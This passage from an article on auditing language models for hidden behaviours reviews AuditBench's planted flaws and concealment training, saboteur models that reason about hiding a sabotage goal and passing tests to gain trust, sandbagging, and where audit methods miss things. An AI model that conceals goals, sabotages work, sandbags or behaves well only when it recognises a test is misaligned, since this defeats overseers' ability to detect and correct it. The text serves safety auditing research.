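This model would be a hard test for reward inference. According to *When are concealment features learned*, the release includes checkpoints from three stages: training on documents about the biases, DPO training to exploit them, and training to resist interrogation. An auditor could fit a reward to the change at each stage. The fit might show that DPO favoured several odd habits, but the objective connecting them is to do whatever the model thinks reward models favour. A reward that is a weighted sum of the known habits wouldn't predict what the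 model does when it learns of a new bias.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test auditing tools on a wider range of flaws. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Using every combination produced 56 models. They report that, without concealment training, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts and models trained on documents confessed on about 51%. The stronger concealment training reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

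An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and having the target write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and writing the start of the target's replies, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
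| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a second language model generated varied prompts. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them. The investigator never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

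How the researchers trained the target mattered as much as the tools. Average success was 51.3% on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. In the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These success rates come from a more lenient test than a real audit, because nine of the ten guesses can be false alarms. Some of the planted behaviours may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and the lower confidence limit of its lead over ordinary Qwen had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, so an auditor might miss a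 behaviour in one of the other six because the behaviour is weak.

None of AuditBench's 13 tool set-ups involves fitting a reward function. There also appears to be no published test of reward inference on models with planted hidden behaviours, although one may exist. Bou and colleagues and Beigi and colleagues knew the training rewards of the models they tested, so their tests were not blind.

AuditBench would make a blind test fairly easy, since ordinary Llama 3.3 70B can serve as the baseline. One group of auditors would get a reward fitted to the differences between the models, and another would get only the replies. Some targets should have no planted behaviour, to measure false alarms. Reward inference would probably detect flattery, which appears in most replies. It would probably miss the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, unless the prompts included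 users who said they worked there. The AuditBench investigator found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs against models with the weaker concealment training when it used a tool that made the target write users' messages. This worked because the target itself invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. An auditor could use those messages as prompts and fit the reward to the replies.

### What each audit method can miss

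| Method | Access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | Many replies, preferably from a baseline too | Rare behaviour, and anything outside the prompts and features |
| Behavioural probing | A chat interface | Behaviour whose trigger nobody tries |
| Activation analysis | The model's weights | Goals that nobody recognises in the activations |
| Reading the model's reasoning | The text the model writes before it answers | Motives the model doesn't write down |

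Reward inference is weak on rare behaviour because the fit depends mostly on common replies. Suppose training raises the rate of sabotage from one reply in 10,000 to one in 100. The log ratio for sabotage is large (4.6), but if a network is trained to pick the trained model's reply from a pair, learning to recognise sabotage improves its accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Someone who reads the worst transcripts may find the problem much sooner.

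Activation analysis can identify the right subject without revealing the behaviour. One AuditBench model secretly hardcodes the answers to test cases when it can't solve a programming problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming in the model's activations, but the investigator then asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. With a model opposed to AI regulation, the same tool raised the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16, though two of the tools with generated prompts reached 15. Real flaws may be harder to see in activations than planted ones, because planting a flaw through narrow fine-tuning changes a small and unusually readable part of the network.

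A model's written reasoning can reveal a motive that isn't apparent from its actions. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work. In one test, an employee demanded that the model deploy another AI system without authorisation. The model refused, which would look like good behaviour to an auditor who fitted a reward to its actions alone. But in its reasoning, the model referred to a "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic" and considered whether the request was a test that it could pass to gain trust. The researchers hadn't trained these models to conceal their aims, and a model that had learned to do so might write nothing incriminating.

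Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is hard to detect with any method that relies on behaviour, because a model that could do better and one that couldn't can get the same low score. This is another form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* acknowledges that its planted sandbaggers were probably too similar to harmless models whose full abilities nobody had drawn out.

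### False assurance

The most dangerous audit result is a clean report on an unsafe model. Treutlein and colleagues tested for this by giving one human auditor about 2,100 automated audit transcripts for each of five models, the three saboteurs and two benign ones. The auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these were hard to notice among thousands in which all five models behaved somewhat erratically. The human auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An inferred reward also summarizes thousands of replies, so an auditor should read the replies that the reward scores highest and those it explains worst.

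Finding no sabotage in a sample of conversations also rules out less than it seems to. If a model commits sabotage in one conversation in 1,000, an auditor who reads 500 has a 61% chance of seeing none. After 3,000 conversations without sabotage, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1% for conversations of that kind. But if the model recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves well in those, only 300 are informative, and the upper limit rises to about 1%.

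Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to recognise tests, and they list doing so as future work. Their result supports the claim that this kind of audit can catch a model that makes no effort to hide, but it is weak evidence about whether the audit would catch one that tries to.

More realistic tests may help, and realism depends partly on the background material the auditor is given. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), audits for reward hacking that paired Grok with DeepSeek scored 6.78 for realism when the automated auditor had no background material and 8.27 when it had a real codebase. The codebase made much less difference in audits for sycophancy. Two automated audits of the same model may therefore disagree because the auditors had different material.

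### What an audit report should state

A reader needs enough detail to judge where the finding applies and what could overturn it. For the chat model, the report could include these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access | Samples from the trained model and its baseline; no activations, token probabilities or training reward |
| Behaviour sampled | 900 harmless questions put to both models, 400 answers under by-the-word pricing and 400 draft choices |
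| Behavioural model | Exponential formula relative to the baseline, with β unknown |
| Features | Padding, marked by people who didn't know which model wrote the reply |
| Remaining ambiguity | A preference that applies only to writing and a writing habit fit equally well; the strength of the training reward is unknown |
| Failed tests | The model chose the padded draft 52% of the time, against a prediction of 67% |
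| Test recognition | The number of replies that mention a test, and the results without them |
| Domain | Single answers to harmless questions in English |

The report should include the failed test, because a reader who saw only the fitted weight and the successful prediction would reasonably believe that the model values padding. The entry on domain should also list what the audit didn't cover, which here includes refusals, long conversations, other languages and work as an agent.

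If an AI system carried out part of the audit, the report should name that system and describe the material it received. The report should also give the exact version of the target and the system prompts used. After the target is updated, the auditor can ask the new version the same 900 questions and check whether the weight on padding has changed.
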